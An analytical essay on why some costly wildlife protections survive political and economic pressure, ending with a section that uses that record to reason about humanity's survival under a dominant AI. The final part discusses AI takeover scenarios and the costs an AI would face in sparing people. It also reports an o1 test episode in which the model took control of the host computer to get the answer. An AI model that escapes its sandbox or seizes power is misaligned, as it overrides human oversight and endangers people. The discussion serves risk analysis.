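Suppose a rare salamander needs 100 square kilometers of a valley, and a mining company holds a lease on 10 of them. Under the critical habitat rule, if the company submits credible evidence that designation would cost it $5 million, the Service must compare the benefits of excluding those 10 square kilometers with the benefits of including them. It must give weight to the company's firsthand information unless other evidence rebuts it. If the benefits of exclusion are greater, the Service must exclude the land unless doing so would cause the salamander to go extinct.

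Extinction is therefore the only fixed limit, but it is a weak one when requests arrive one at a time. Losing 10 square kilometers of habitat probably wouldn't drive the salamander extinct, and neither would losing the next 10. The limit would work only if officials added up the losses. It is also unclear how they should weigh $5 million against a somewhat better chance of the salamander's survival.

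#### The case for the rules

Supporters say the rules bring the government back to what Congress wrote. The Act bans take only for endangered species. For threatened species, it requires the government to issue whatever rules are "necessary and advisable" for their conservation. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2026) argues that this does not authorize the "indiscriminate" extension of the ban to all of them. The National Marine Fisheries Service has always written a separate rule for each threatened species.

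Opponents of automatic protection also argue that it gave landowners no reason to help species recover. If a species improves from endangered to threatened and the restrictions stay the same, landowners gain nothing from its recovery. The Rocky Mountain Elk Foundation and the Property and Environment Research Center, which favors market approaches to conservation, sued over automatic protection in March 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Groups Seek to Scrap Biden-Era Endangered Species Rule Overhaul* (2025) reports. Their argument is plausible, because landowners in North Carolina responded to woodpecker rules by cutting trees early.

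In the Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026), Burgum says that the Act has been used "to stop almost any new project in America" and that nearly 97% of all species ever listed are still on the list. The first claim is far from true, since the Service's own records show that it stopped no projects in more than seven years of consultations. The 97% figure is roughly accurate but doesn't show that protection fails, because most species were already very rare when the government listed them and Congress has provided only a small fraction of the money that recovery plans call for.

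#### The case against them

Critics expect industries to win exceptions for the activities that threaten a species. Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity told the Associated Press (republished by ABC News) that exempting industries that destroy habitat would often mean "exempting the main threat to those species". In its complaint against the critical habitat rule, Earthjustice (2026) argues that the rule gives industry an "effective veto" over protecting essential habitat. Former agency directors from both parties have also condemned the loss of habitat protections in a letter (Price, 2026, *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act*).

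A company can force an analysis but not its result, so "veto" is an exaggeration. Still, the rule goes further than the Act requires. Supporters are right that the Act requires the government to consider economic effects, but it only allows the government to exclude an area when the benefits of doing so are greater. The Service has bound itself to exclude the area in that case.

Under the Act, the government may extend the ban on take to a threatened species. The text doesn't specify whether officials must decide this case by case, so it allows either a blanket rule or individual rules. The harm from the new approach will depend mostly on how quickly and strictly the Service writes the individual rules, and there are none to judge it by yet.

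Officials had a good deal of discretion even without these rules. In the week they announced the rules, they sharply reduced the Canada lynx's critical habitat in the Rocky Mountains, even though the new method for exclusions applies only to decisions made after August 20. The Service had also stopped enforcing automatic protection a year before abolishing it. In August 2025 the government and the groups suing over the rule jointly asked a judge to pause the case, and the judge agreed.

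In March 2026 a federal judge in California struck down four similar regulations from 2019 on consultation and critical habitat, ruling that they unlawfully narrowed the Endangered Species Act. The government appealed in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Interior Appeals Ruling Vacating Endangered Species Regulations* (2026).

### The lizard in the oil field

The dunes sagebrush lizard lives only on sand dunes covered in low oak shrubs in southeastern New Mexico and western Texas. The dunes lie in the Permian Basin, which produces nearly half of US crude oil. Roads and well pads break up the dunes, and since about 2017 companies have also dug up sand there for fracking.

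The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list the dunes sagebrush lizard in 2010. It withdrew the proposal in 2012, after oil companies and ranchers had enrolled land in voluntary conservation agreements. In May 2024 it listed the lizard as endangered, after concluding that it was functionally extinct in 47% of its range. Texas sued a few months later, and in 2026 the government agreed to drop the listing.

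The Service could not legally consider the oil industry's costs when deciding whether to list the lizard, so Texas argued that it had relied on assumptions instead of the best available data and had given too little credit to the voluntary agreements. The data were open to some dispute, because nobody had counted the lizards across their whole range and the Service judged their condition largely from maps of dunes and wells. Field studies supported this method, having found far fewer lizards in places with 13 or more wells per square mile.

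In 2012 the Service predicted that the voluntary agreements would protect the lizard, and the courts accepted its reasoning. The boom in fracking sand came later. By 2024, after twelve years of experience with the agreements, the Service no longer thought they were enough.

A species can lose its listing without any finding that it is safe. In 2025 the Service asked a court to cancel the listing of the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse whose range includes part of the same oil country, saying it had not properly justified treating the birds as two separate populations. The judge canceled the listing that August. Even if the Service was right about its mistake, the grouse was no less endangered than before.

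Cost explains fairly well why Texas and the oil industry opposed protecting the lizard. The government's reason for giving in is less clear, because this administration has resisted new listings almost everywhere, including in places with no oil. If the real reason were an error in the science or the paperwork, the Service would probably correct it and decide again promptly. Researchers could also check whether the government abandons its legal defense of listings more often in oil fields than elsewhere.

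### Mining inside protected areas

A government can also keep both the law and the list unchanged but fail to enforce them. The gillnet ban meant to protect the vaquita failed this way, as did protection in many parks in Rondônia. Mining is a useful test of enforcement because it is profitable and the damage is visible by satellite.

Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas*, combined satellite records of forest loss with two worldwide maps of mines and the boundaries of protected areas. They counted the natural forest lost inside mine sites between 2001 and 2020. For protected areas created after 2000, they counted only losses from the year of creation onward, so that earlier clearing wasn't treated as a failure of protection.

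Mines directly destroyed about 12,865 square kilometers of forest, of which about 1,372 (11%) were in protected areas. Roughly 85% of the loss inside protected areas was in South America. Mines also cleared about 4,113 square kilometers in the 10 kilometers surrounding protected areas, three times as much as inside them. This suggests the boundaries deterred some miners, although protected areas also tend to be in places that are hard to reach.

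By 2020, 1,372 square kilometers of forest had been lost where mines and protected areas overlapped. That is tiny compared with the world's 20 million square kilometers of protected land, but it was 42% of the roughly 3,265 square kilometers of forest in those overlapping areas.

The share of mining losses that fell inside protected areas rose to about 19% in 2016–2020. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing pressure on parks. But part of the rise may be due to new parks. Governments created many during those years, and clearing at an existing mine began to count once a new park surrounded it.

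The study also classed 544 mines, 27% of those that had cleared protected forest, as still active. Most of these had done more than a fifth of their clearing in 2018–2020. A mine that cleared the same amount every year for 20 years would have done only 15% in those three years and would not have counted as active, so the 27% is probably too low. The definition also favors mines that did much of their clearing late, so the finding that clearing was speeding up at 79% of the active mines means little.

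#### How much of it was illegal

The maps show where the mines are but not whether they are licensed, so the 1,372 square kilometers include legal mining. The Tapajós Environmental Protection Area in Brazil, for instance, has large numbers of gold miners. It allows mining with a license, but many of the miners don't have one. Nature reserves, wilderness areas and national parks usually have much stricter rules, and they accounted for only about 67 square kilometers, or 5% of the loss. That figure is the closest thing in the study to a measure of failed enforcement, but it is surely too low, because many miners in the other areas were also breaking the law.

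The timing of forest loss from mining only partly matches the price of gold. Worldwide, the loss rose until 2012 and then slowed, much as the price did. Inside protected areas, it kept rising until 2017, several years after gold had fallen well below its peak. Miners who have already built airstrips and camps in a park may stay even when the price falls.

### Salmon, wolves and power lines

Other countries, including some with very different laws and politics, weaken protections in similar ways. Recent cases involved a legislature in Australia, an international treaty in Europe and a court in India.

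#### Australia's Maugean skate

The Maugean skate is a small relative of the stingray. Its only known surviving population lives in Macquarie Harbour in Tasmania, and Australia listed it as endangered in 2004. Salmon farms there use up oxygen that the skate needs, because the salmon breathe it and their decaying waste consumes it. Surveys suggested that the number of skates fell by almost half between 2014 and 2021.

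In 2023 conservation groups asked the environment minister to reconsider a 2012 decision that had let the farms expand without a full federal assessment. If she had reversed it, the farms might have had to stop while officials assessed them. Tasmania's salmon industry is worth more than A$1 billion a year, but the harbor produces only a small part of that. The farms support at most a few hundred jobs, many around the small town of Strahan.

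In March 2025, days before the government called an election, Parliament removed the minister's power to reopen such decisions when an industry has operated under state management for years. The skate remained listed, and the general ban on harming listed species did not change. The next minister concluded that he could no longer revisit the 2012 decision, and the farms stayed. The sum at stake was small nationally, but both main parties wanted votes in northern Tasmania.

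The government also paid for captive breeding and for machines that pump oxygen into the harbor. Monitoring published in 2025 suggested that skate numbers had recovered to about their 2014 level. If the recovery lasts, Australia may have found a way to keep both the skate and the farms, though one year of low oxygen could reverse it.

#### The wolf in Europe

The European Union had about 20,000 wolves in 2023, almost twice as many as a decade earlier. Each year they kill at least 65,000 farm animals, and governments pay farmers somewhat less than €20 million in compensation. That is about a millionth of the EU's economic output, the share that Christiano thinks humanity would easily spend on weaker creatures. Fences, guard dogs and farmers' time cost more, but even several times that amount would be small for the EU as a whole.

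In December 2024 the countries in the Bern Convention, Europe's main wildlife treaty, voted to move the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected". The EU changed its own law to match in 2025. Member states can now allow regular hunting, whereas before they could permit killing only as an exception. They must still keep wolf populations in good condition and may keep the stricter rules. They have until January 2027 to adapt their laws.

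Europeans have therefore not abandoned the wolf. As in Montana and Idaho, governments could justify relaxing the rules because wolves had recovered, and farmers gave them a motive to do so. But the case suggests that a rich society may loosen a protection even when its total cost is very small, if a few people bear most of that cost.

#### India's bustard

The great Indian bustard is a heavy bird with poor forward vision, and it flies into power lines. Only about 150 are left in the wild, nearly all in the deserts of Rajasthan. Government scientists estimated that power lines killed around 18 a year, far more than such a slow-breeding species can withstand.

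In April 2021 India's Supreme Court restricted overhead power lines across about 99,000 square kilometers and ordered companies to bury them where feasible. The area has some of the best sun and wind in India. The government told the court that burying high-voltage lines over such distances was technically impractical and very expensive, and that the order would slow the country's shift away from coal. In March 2024 the court withdrew the general restriction and asked an expert committee for a new plan.

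The court adopted most of the committee's plan in December 2025. The special rules now cover about 14,750 square kilometers, roughly 85% less than the original order did, but they are more definite. Companies may not build new wind turbines or large solar parks there, and they must bury or reroute the most dangerous lines within two years.

The judges said openly that they withdrew the 2021 order at least partly because of its cost. It is less clear whether the bustard is worse off, because companies had buried few power lines under that order. As with the vaquita, a smaller area could protect the animals better if the rules there are enforced. The deadline for moving the lines is December 2027, and a breeding program holds several dozen bustards in captivity in case the wild ones die out.

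## What made some costly protections last

Governments sometimes restore a protection after weakening it. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that governments reversed 24% of the cutbacks in their worldwide count, and 67% of those in Amazonian countries. Governments offset only about 5% by protecting land elsewhere.

These shares come to about 900 reversals worldwide, roughly 295 of them in Amazonia, so governments elsewhere reversed about 18% of their cutbacks. The Amazonian share is high at least partly because Colombia and Peru undid many of their changes to national law, and undoing one such change can count as dozens of reversals.

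Restoring legal protection does not always restore the habitat. Suppose a legislature removes 30 square kilometers of Heron Valley from the park for mining and returns the land ten years later. If a mining company has cleared 12 square kilometers by then, the cutback counts as reversed, but the cleared forest may need a century or more to grow back, and a species that lived only there may be extinct.

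Restoring lost protection can still help. In Yosemite, forests that Congress permanently removed from the park are now more fragmented than those it later returned. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of restoring protection, though, because Congress would have found it easier to return land that nobody had logged or built on.

### Thirty years of votes on the Arctic refuge

The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge covers 19 million acres of northeastern Alaska. The long dispute over the refuge concerns its coastal plain, 1.57 million acres used by caribou and polar bears. In 1980 Congress banned oil development there unless a later Congress allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge* (2026) cites an estimate of 7.7 billion barrels of recoverable oil under the federal land, slightly more than the country used in 2025. At $60 a barrel, the oil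 would be worth about $460 billion, before the considerable cost of extracting it.

Golden Kroner and colleagues count 114 failed proposals over 30 years before Congress opened the plain in 2017. The main votes up to 2012 appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge (ANWR)* (2020), a legislative history. Here they are next to the approximate US oil price at the time:

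| Date | Result | Price per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Senate majority of 50–44, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate | $23 |
| Late 1995 | Both houses approved drilling in a budget bill, which President Clinton vetoed | $18 |
| April 2002 | Senate refused, 46–54 | $26 |
| December 2005 | Senate majority of 56–44, again short of 60 | $58 |
| May 2008 | Senate refused, 42–56 | $125 |
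| March 2012 | Senate refused, 41–57 | $106 |
| December 2017 | Approved in a tax bill, 51–48 in the Senate | $57 |

Party control matches the timing of Congress's decision to allow drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge better than the price of oil does. Drilling lost heavily in 2008 and 2012, when Democrats ran the Senate, and passed in 2017, when oil cost about half as much. In 2017 Republicans held both houses and the presidency, and they used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

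Republicans also controlled the House, Senate and presidency in 2005, but failed to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling. In November, the Senate voted to keep drilling in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, but a group of House Republicans who opposed drilling got it removed. In December, the Senate's 60-vote rule blocked another attempt.

#### Does a developer need to win only once?

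Conservationists often complain that they have to defeat every proposal because a developer needs only one to pass. If each of the 114 proposals had a 2% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would fail would be about 10% (0.98^114). The real proposals were not independent, and most had no serious chance, but a few likely proposals can raise the overall chance that one passes as much as many unlikely ones.

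Events since 2017 show that companies needed leases, permits, money and victories in court as well as a win in Congress. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the first two lease sales to bring the federal government $1.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge (ANWR)*, an overview from soon after the law passed. The first sale, in January 2021, drew about $14 million in bids. Most of the leases went to the Alaska Industrial Development and Export Authority (AIDEA), a state-owned corporation, and the Congressional Research Service notes that two private companies later gave theirs up.

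President Joe Biden suspended the program, and his administration canceled AIDEA's leases. A second sale in January 2025, on stricter terms, drew no bids. AIDEA blamed the terms, while others cited the remote location, the cost of Arctic work, outdated data and the risk of lawsuits.

The Trump administration reopened the whole coastal plain in October 2025, after a federal judge ruled the lease cancellation unlawful. It offered nearly 690,000 acres in June 2026. Two bidders, AIDEA and Hex Energy, took about 72,000 acres for $3.7 million, or roughly $51 an acre (Associated Press, *Limited interest in latest oil and gas lease sale*, 2026). Larry Persily, who has long followed Alaska's oil industry, said the companies with enough money to develop the refuge "have no appetite for it" (Early, *ANWR lease sale draws $3.7M in winning bids*, 2026).

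AIDEA has authorized up to $190 million for leases, studies and seismic surveys, hoping to attract an oil company as a partner. *Oil hunt in Arctic refuge is on hold until at least mid-January* (Brooks, 2026) reports that in early November AIDEA said the work was on hold until at least mid-January 2027. Alaska's incoming governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, asked AIDEA's board to postpone further decisions until he took office on December 7. As of November 19, a federal judge had not yet ruled on three lawsuits against the leasing program, according to *Kreiss-Tomkins asks AIDEA's board to hold off until he takes office* (Alaska News, 2026).

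Nine years after Congress opened the plain, nobody is drilling there. One win is enough for developers when it quickly causes irreversible change, as at Tellico, where the reservoir began to fill within months of the vote. An oil lease doesn't change the land until somebody uses it, which gives opponents time to win an election or a lawsuit.

The 2017 law still left the refuge's defenders worse off, because they now need an act of Congress to ban drilling permanently, whereas drilling itself used to require one. Democrats tried to repeal the leasing program in 2021 and failed. The 2017 law also required Biden's officials to hold the 2025 sale, and a budget law passed that July requires at least four more. The refuge may have survived since 2017 partly because oil companies no longer have much interest in it, in which case protecting it has recently been fairly cheap.

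### Bans that are hard to repeal

Golden Kroner and colleagues suggest requiring lawmakers to debate cutbacks separately from other policies, which would have kept the refuge out of a tax bill. In *Global response to protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement (PADDD)* (2021), IUCN's members called on governments to put cutbacks through a process equivalent to the one for creating a protected area. A few places have gone further and made a protection harder to remove than an ordinary law.

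Since 1895 New York's constitution has required that the state's forest preserve "be forever kept as wild forest lands". The preserve now covers about 3 million acres in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains. Two separately elected legislatures and then the voters must approve any amendment to the clause.

Voters have approved about 20 such amendments in 130 years. Most allowed a small area to be used for a highway, ski trails, an airport or a cemetery, and several required the state to add other land in return. In 1955 voters rejected an amendment for a dam at Panther Mountain by more than two to one. They have been more willing to approve amendments recently. In 2013 they narrowly approved a mining company's trade of other land for 200 acres next to its mine, and in 2025 they approved sports facilities on land near Lake Placid.

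The courts have also read the clause strictly. In 1930 they blocked a bobsled run for the Winter Olympics because it meant felling about 2,500 trees, and in 2021 they stopped the state from cutting wide snowmobile trails.

The timber in the preserve must be worth a good deal, but nobody has found anything there as valuable as an oil field. Protection also had economic benefits from the start, and many of its early supporters wanted it in order to keep water flowing to the Hudson River and the Erie Canal. The clause has survived many proposals to relax it for modest gains, though voters approved quite a few of them. It is hard to say how they would vote if the gain were very large.

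#### The Antarctic mining ban

The Antarctic mining ban is even harder to lift. The 1991 Madrid Protocol forbids all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although news reports sometimes say it expires in 2048. Until then, the countries with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can change the ban only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a conference to review it.

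Even then, three-quarters of the voting countries would have to ratify a change, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules for mining would have to be in force first. A member can leave the protocol only if a conference adopts a change that has not taken effect three years later. It can then give notice and leave after another two years.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has faced almost no economic pressure. Ice about two kilometers thick covers nearly all of the continent, and no company has found a deposit there that would be profitable to mine. Governments once took the prospect of mining seriously enough to agree on a treaty to regulate it, in 1988, but they abandoned the treaty when Australia and France refused to sign. They banned mining before any country had mines or miners there to defend, which is probably the easiest time to do it.

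### The whaling moratorium

Whaling, by contrast, was an existing industry when governments tried to stop it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial hunting from the 1985–86 season. But the treaty lets any member opt out by objecting in time, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected.

The United States threatened to reduce Japan's fishing rights in American waters, and Japan withdrew its objection. The United States soon phased out those rights anyway to make room for its own boats, so it could not use the threat again. From 1987 Japan hunted whales under permits for scientific research and sold the meat. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as research under the treaty. Japan designed a new research program, then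 left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Norway kept its objection to the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling and resumed whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation about the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Measured by catches, the whaling moratorium has done well despite all the exceptions. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales in a single year in the early 1960s, while Norway and Japan together now usually kill fewer than 1,000 a year. Whalers have still killed tens of thousands of whales since the moratorium began.

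Falling profits explain much of the durability of the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. Vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced whale oil long before the vote, and whalers had killed so many of the largest whales that the rest were expensive to find. Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963, and Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978. Most of the countries that voted for the moratorium had no whaling industry left or had never had one. Most of the countries that still had one objected.

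National pride and the politics of whaling towns presumably matter as well as profit, since Japan's government has subsidized whaling for decades even though few Japanese people eat much whale meat. The moratorium and the threat of sanctions probably also discouraged companies elsewhere from resuming whaling. Whale numbers have since recovered in many places, and nobody knows whether the moratorium would hold if whale products became valuable again.

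Earlier rules had failed while whaling was still profitable. The Soviet Union killed well over 100,000 whales without reporting them, some of them from species that were already protected. Its illegal catches fell sharply after 1972, when countries began to put observers on one another's ships.

### Suing the government

In the United States, private groups do some of this monitoring. They can bring citizen suits under the Endangered Species Act, and they can also sue under a more general law that lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies.

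The Utah prairie dog is a threatened rodent that digs burrows under fields, lawns and runways, and many local residents resent it. Property owners in Cedar City sued to end its federal protection on private land. They won in 2014 but lost on appeal in 2017. The Fish and Wildlife Service then made it easier for developers in some counties to get permits to kill or displace the animals, provided the developers reduced and offset the harm as far as practicable.

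Friends of Animals, a conservation group, sued over this plan. A trial court upheld it in 2024, but on August 12, 2026, an appeals court ruled that the plan did not do enough to make up for the effects of development. Cheuk (2026), in *Appeals court rules Trump conservation plan failed to protect Utah prairie dogs*, quotes the group's lawyer, Jennifer Best, as saying that the Service must "consider the quality of the habitat" it lets developers destroy. The Service can presumably write a better plan, so the ruling may make development slower and more expensive without preventing it.

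Other groups won similar cases that summer. In June a judge ruled against oil and gas lease sales in sage grouse habitat, according to Farah's *Court nixes oil and gas lease sales in sage grouse country* (2026). The ruling affected thousands of leases, but the judge delayed its effect so the government could appeal. In August a judge canceled a land swap that would have allowed a road through Alaska's Izembek refuge. Residents had wanted the road to reach medical help in winter. The Center for Biological Diversity sued with three Native villages, whose people hunt the geese that use the refuge, according to the center's *Alaska Victory* (2026).

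Outsiders can also defend a protection in court when the government stops doing so. After officials made clear they would no longer defend the lesser prairie-chicken's listing, an appeals court let two environmental groups join the case, as Law360's *5th Circ. Says Enviro Groups Timely In Prairie-Chicken Fight* reports.

But judges hear only plaintiffs with a personal stake in the case, a requirement called standing. An animal's danger of extinction isn't enough unless some person would also lose something, such as the chance to see it. In August 2026 a judge ruled that groups challenging the revival of offshore drilling lacked standing, at least for now (Farah, 2026, *Trump’s offshore drilling revival survives early court challenge*). Lawmakers can also bar such lawsuits altogether, as Congress did for its decision to delist gray wolves.

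### Britain's £100 million bat barrier

The exact cost of a protection is rarely known, but a bat barrier in Britain is a famous exception. HS2, a high-speed railway under construction between London and Birmingham, passes Sheephouse Wood in Buckinghamshire, where the rare Bechstein's bat lives. The state-owned company building the line designed a curved barrier over the track, about 900 meters long, to keep bats away from the trains. In November 2024 the company's chairman, Jon Thompson, put the cost at more than £100 million and said there was no evidence that high-speed trains harm bats.

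The area has an estimated 300 Bechstein's bats, so the barrier costs around £330,000 per bat. The total is about 30 millionths of Britain's annual economic output, for one species at one wood. That is a lot by Christiano's measure of kindness, although Britain is spreading the cost over several years.

The law required the company to avoid harming a strictly protected species, and its engineers chose a design that met the requirement, so no minister had to decide whether 300 bats were worth £100 million. Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser, said it had not demanded that particular structure, so the company's own choices may account for some of the cost.

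Once the price became public, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the barrier absurd and used it to argue for looser planning rules. In December 2025 Parliament passed a law that lets some developers pay into a fund for nature instead of protecting wildlife at each site. Starmer's party had promised planning reform before the public heard about the bats, so the barrier did not cause the law, but it helped the government argue for it. Supporters of the fund argue that the same money can do more for wildlife elsewhere. They may well be right, but spending it elsewhere does little for the animals at the site being developed.

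### Public attachment, difficult rules and organized defenders

These protections may have lasted because people cared about the wildlife, because the rules were hard to change, or because organized groups could sue or vote. Most cases had all three, so only a few help separate their effects.

The best evidence for public attachment is New York's 1955 referendum, in which voters rejected a dam. But most of them had little to gain from it, and hiking and conservation groups had campaigned against it for years. In the Arctic refuge, the people closest to the wildlife disagree about drilling. The Gwich'in, who depend on the caribou, oppose it. Leaders in Kaktovik, the only community inside the refuge, support it, and the village corporation owns 92,000 acres of the coastal plain, according to Alaska News' *Federal judge hears bid Thursday to throw out Arctic refuge oil leasing* (2026).

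The Senate vote of December 2005 is the clearest evidence that rules matter. A majority voted for a bill that would have opened the refuge, and only the 60-vote rule stopped it. Twelve years later a smaller majority succeeded because it needed only 51 votes. The bat barrier also suggests that rules matter, since hardly anyone outside the area knew about the bats until the money was committed. The whaling rules were easy to escape, and the countries that most wanted to hunt did so.

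The prairie dog case is the best evidence that organized defenders help protections last. The outcome changed because a group had the money and legal right to appeal. The law alone can't explain the ruling, because the same law was in force when the Service approved the plan and when the trial court upheld it. Local affection can't explain it either. Such groups rely on donors who care about animals, so attachment still matters, but it can come from people who live far away and bear none of the cost.

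Organized defenders and rules that were hard to change therefore seem to have done more than widespread affection to protect wildlife when the pressure was greatest. They worked mostly by causing delay, which helped when the government changed or the price fell before anyone had done irreversible damage. They were much weaker against a government that could leave the system, as Japan could after it lost in court.

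## How far the record applies to humanity under a dominant AI

Nobody could stop Japan from leaving the International Whaling Commission. A dominant AI could likewise disregard every human court and treaty, so the kind of organized defenders who did so much to protect wildlife might be little help to people. Humans also differ from listed species in how much they cost to protect, how many of them there are and their ability to speak for themselves, and some of these differences are encouraging.

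### The price of sparing humanity

Earth needs sunlight to stay habitable for humans. It receives about one part in 2.2 billion (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the Sun's output. At Earth's distance from the Sun (d, about 150 million kilometers), sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with a radius r of 6,400 kilometers, blocks a disc with an area of πr², so the fraction it receives is r²/(4d²).

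An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). If it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, it would lose one part in 2.2 billion of that energy.

Whether a slightly kind AI could afford the gap depends on what else it owned. Christiano's argument concerns agents that would spend a millionth or a trillionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Here is what those shares would buy if the AI's only resource were light:

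| What the AI controls | A millionth would buy | A trillionth would buy |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | Food energy for 1.7 billion people | Food energy for 1,700 people |
| The Sun's whole output | Sunlight for 2,200 Earths | 1/450 of Earth's sunlight |
| The output of 1,000 such stars | Sunlight for 2.2 million Earths | Sunlight for two Earths |

The first row assumes that a person uses 100 watts and that the AI could turn light into food without losing any energy. Crops capture only around 1% of the light they receive, so with ordinary farming a millionth of the light would feed about 17 million people and a trillionth would feed about 17.

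If an AI controlled the Sun's entire output and gave humans only a trillionth of it, they would have about 380 terawatts. That is roughly 20 times what the world economy uses now and probably enough to keep 8 billion people alive in shelters, but the oceans would freeze for lack of sunlight. If the AI controlled about 450 stars like the Sun, a trillionth of their output would match all the sunlight Earth receives.

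Sparing humanity is therefore likely to take the largest share of the AI's resources at the very beginning, while the AI is confined to Earth and competes with people for land and power stations. The share would shrink if the AI became rich later, but that wouldn't bring back anyone who had died.

#### Would an AI look ahead?

A patient AI might compare what it would lose by keeping people alive with everything it expected to own eventually. Ryan Greenblatt makes this comparison in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. He estimates that this delay would lose well under a billionth of the resources AIs would ultimately control.

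Greenblatt also describes cases in which an AI's slight care for humans would fail to protect them, even though protecting them would require little sacrifice. In one, the AI is impatient. If it valued resources 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of everything it hoped for, or 4,000 times Christiano's millionth. Another case is a race between AIs that can't coordinate, much like the war that Christiano fears.

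An AI might also neglect to protect humanity. Greenblatt says human organizations are bad at tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, though he thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better. The neglect of the dusky seaside sparrow's refuge illustrates this weakness in human organizations.

The wildlife record comes from a period when protection is expensive, because humans still share one planet with the animals they protect. An online essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that the species now in danger are the ones that are hard to save, because they damage human activities or because saving them takes awareness and coordination. A far more capable AI could do all of this with a small share of its resources. If so, the record understates what a slightly kind agent would do once it was rich, though people would still have to survive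 until then.

### Why a small share might still be refused

In the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. He compares Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss.

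Yudkowsky disputes the claim, made by people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He replies that an AI would be slightly worse off for letting sunlight through to Earth, so it would do so only if it wanted something there to have the light. In that case, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because every human body could run on about 800 gigawatts, or only five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

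Like Soares, he doubts that trade would save humans, since an AI could probably find a better use for the sunlight than whatever humans would make with it.

Yudkowsky argues that even if some AIs would be content with less than a whole star, a single ambitious one is enough, and developers will keep building until they get it. He says that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He thinks that training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent, citing a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model. A bug had stopped the target program from starting, so the model found a way to control the test's host computer, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. The episode is decent evidence of persistence within a task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, since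 the exercise was over once the model had the answer.

Critics reply that Arnault does give money away. His family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, which is about a thousandth of his fortune and a thousand times Christiano's millionth. Rich agents evidently do spend small shares of their wealth on things they happen to value, but Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault wouldn't choose to spend his on you.

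A dominant AI might favor humanity over less familiar claimants, because few things would be as prominent to it as the species that built it. It might also prefer other claimants, such as earlier AI models. American wildlife protection gives some support to both guesses, because the money goes disproportionately to popular animals but the law also covers obscure mussels.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong against anyone who expects an AI to spare humanity because the solar system is large. It does little to weaken Christiano's argument, which assumes that the AI cares slightly about humans.

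### Surviving for thousands of years

The average species in the US extinction count had been under protection for 25 years, but people would presumably want to survive an AI's rule for much longer. If a protected species has the same chance, h, of irreversible loss every year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T.

The United States lost 26 of 1,676 species in an average of 25 years, which means that 98.45% survived. Solving (1 − h)²⁵ = 0.9845 gives an h of about 0.00063, or a 1 in 1,600 chance of loss each year. Counting only the four confirmed extinctions gives a much lower h and very different results over long periods:

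| Years | Survival, counting all 26 losses | Survival, counting 4 confirmed losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 38% |

A record that looks excellent over 25 years is therefore compatible with little better than even odds over a thousand.

These percentages illustrate how risk adds up and are not a forecast for humans. Most of the lost species were nearly extinct when the government listed them, whereas there are more than 8 billion people. The average also doesn't show how risk differs between species. If a tenth of them faced all the risk, the first 25 years would look much the same, but about 90% of species would still be alive after 10,000 years.

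Humanity is also a single species, which makes its position worse because a change in a dominant AI's values would affect everyone at once. The 26 species mostly died out separately, from causes such as fire and disease, and about 1,650 others remained.

#### If the risk falls

The result changes a great deal if protection becomes more secure with time. Suppose h starts at the same level but halves every century. The chance of survival then never drops below about 88%, because the later risks become so small. A slower decline helps less. If h stayed constant for a century and then fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the chance of survival would be about 70% after 10,000 years and would keep falling.

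*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even slight care for humans could last indefinitely if AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended changes in their own values and those of their successors. Governments have nothing like this stability. The US rule on threatened species, for example, changed three times between 2019 and 2026.

But h could also rise. If AIs compete for resources and keep building new AIs, those that devote no resources to humans may gradually displace the rest. And an AI that could make its values permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent, so humans could survive securely but be stuck in poor conditions.

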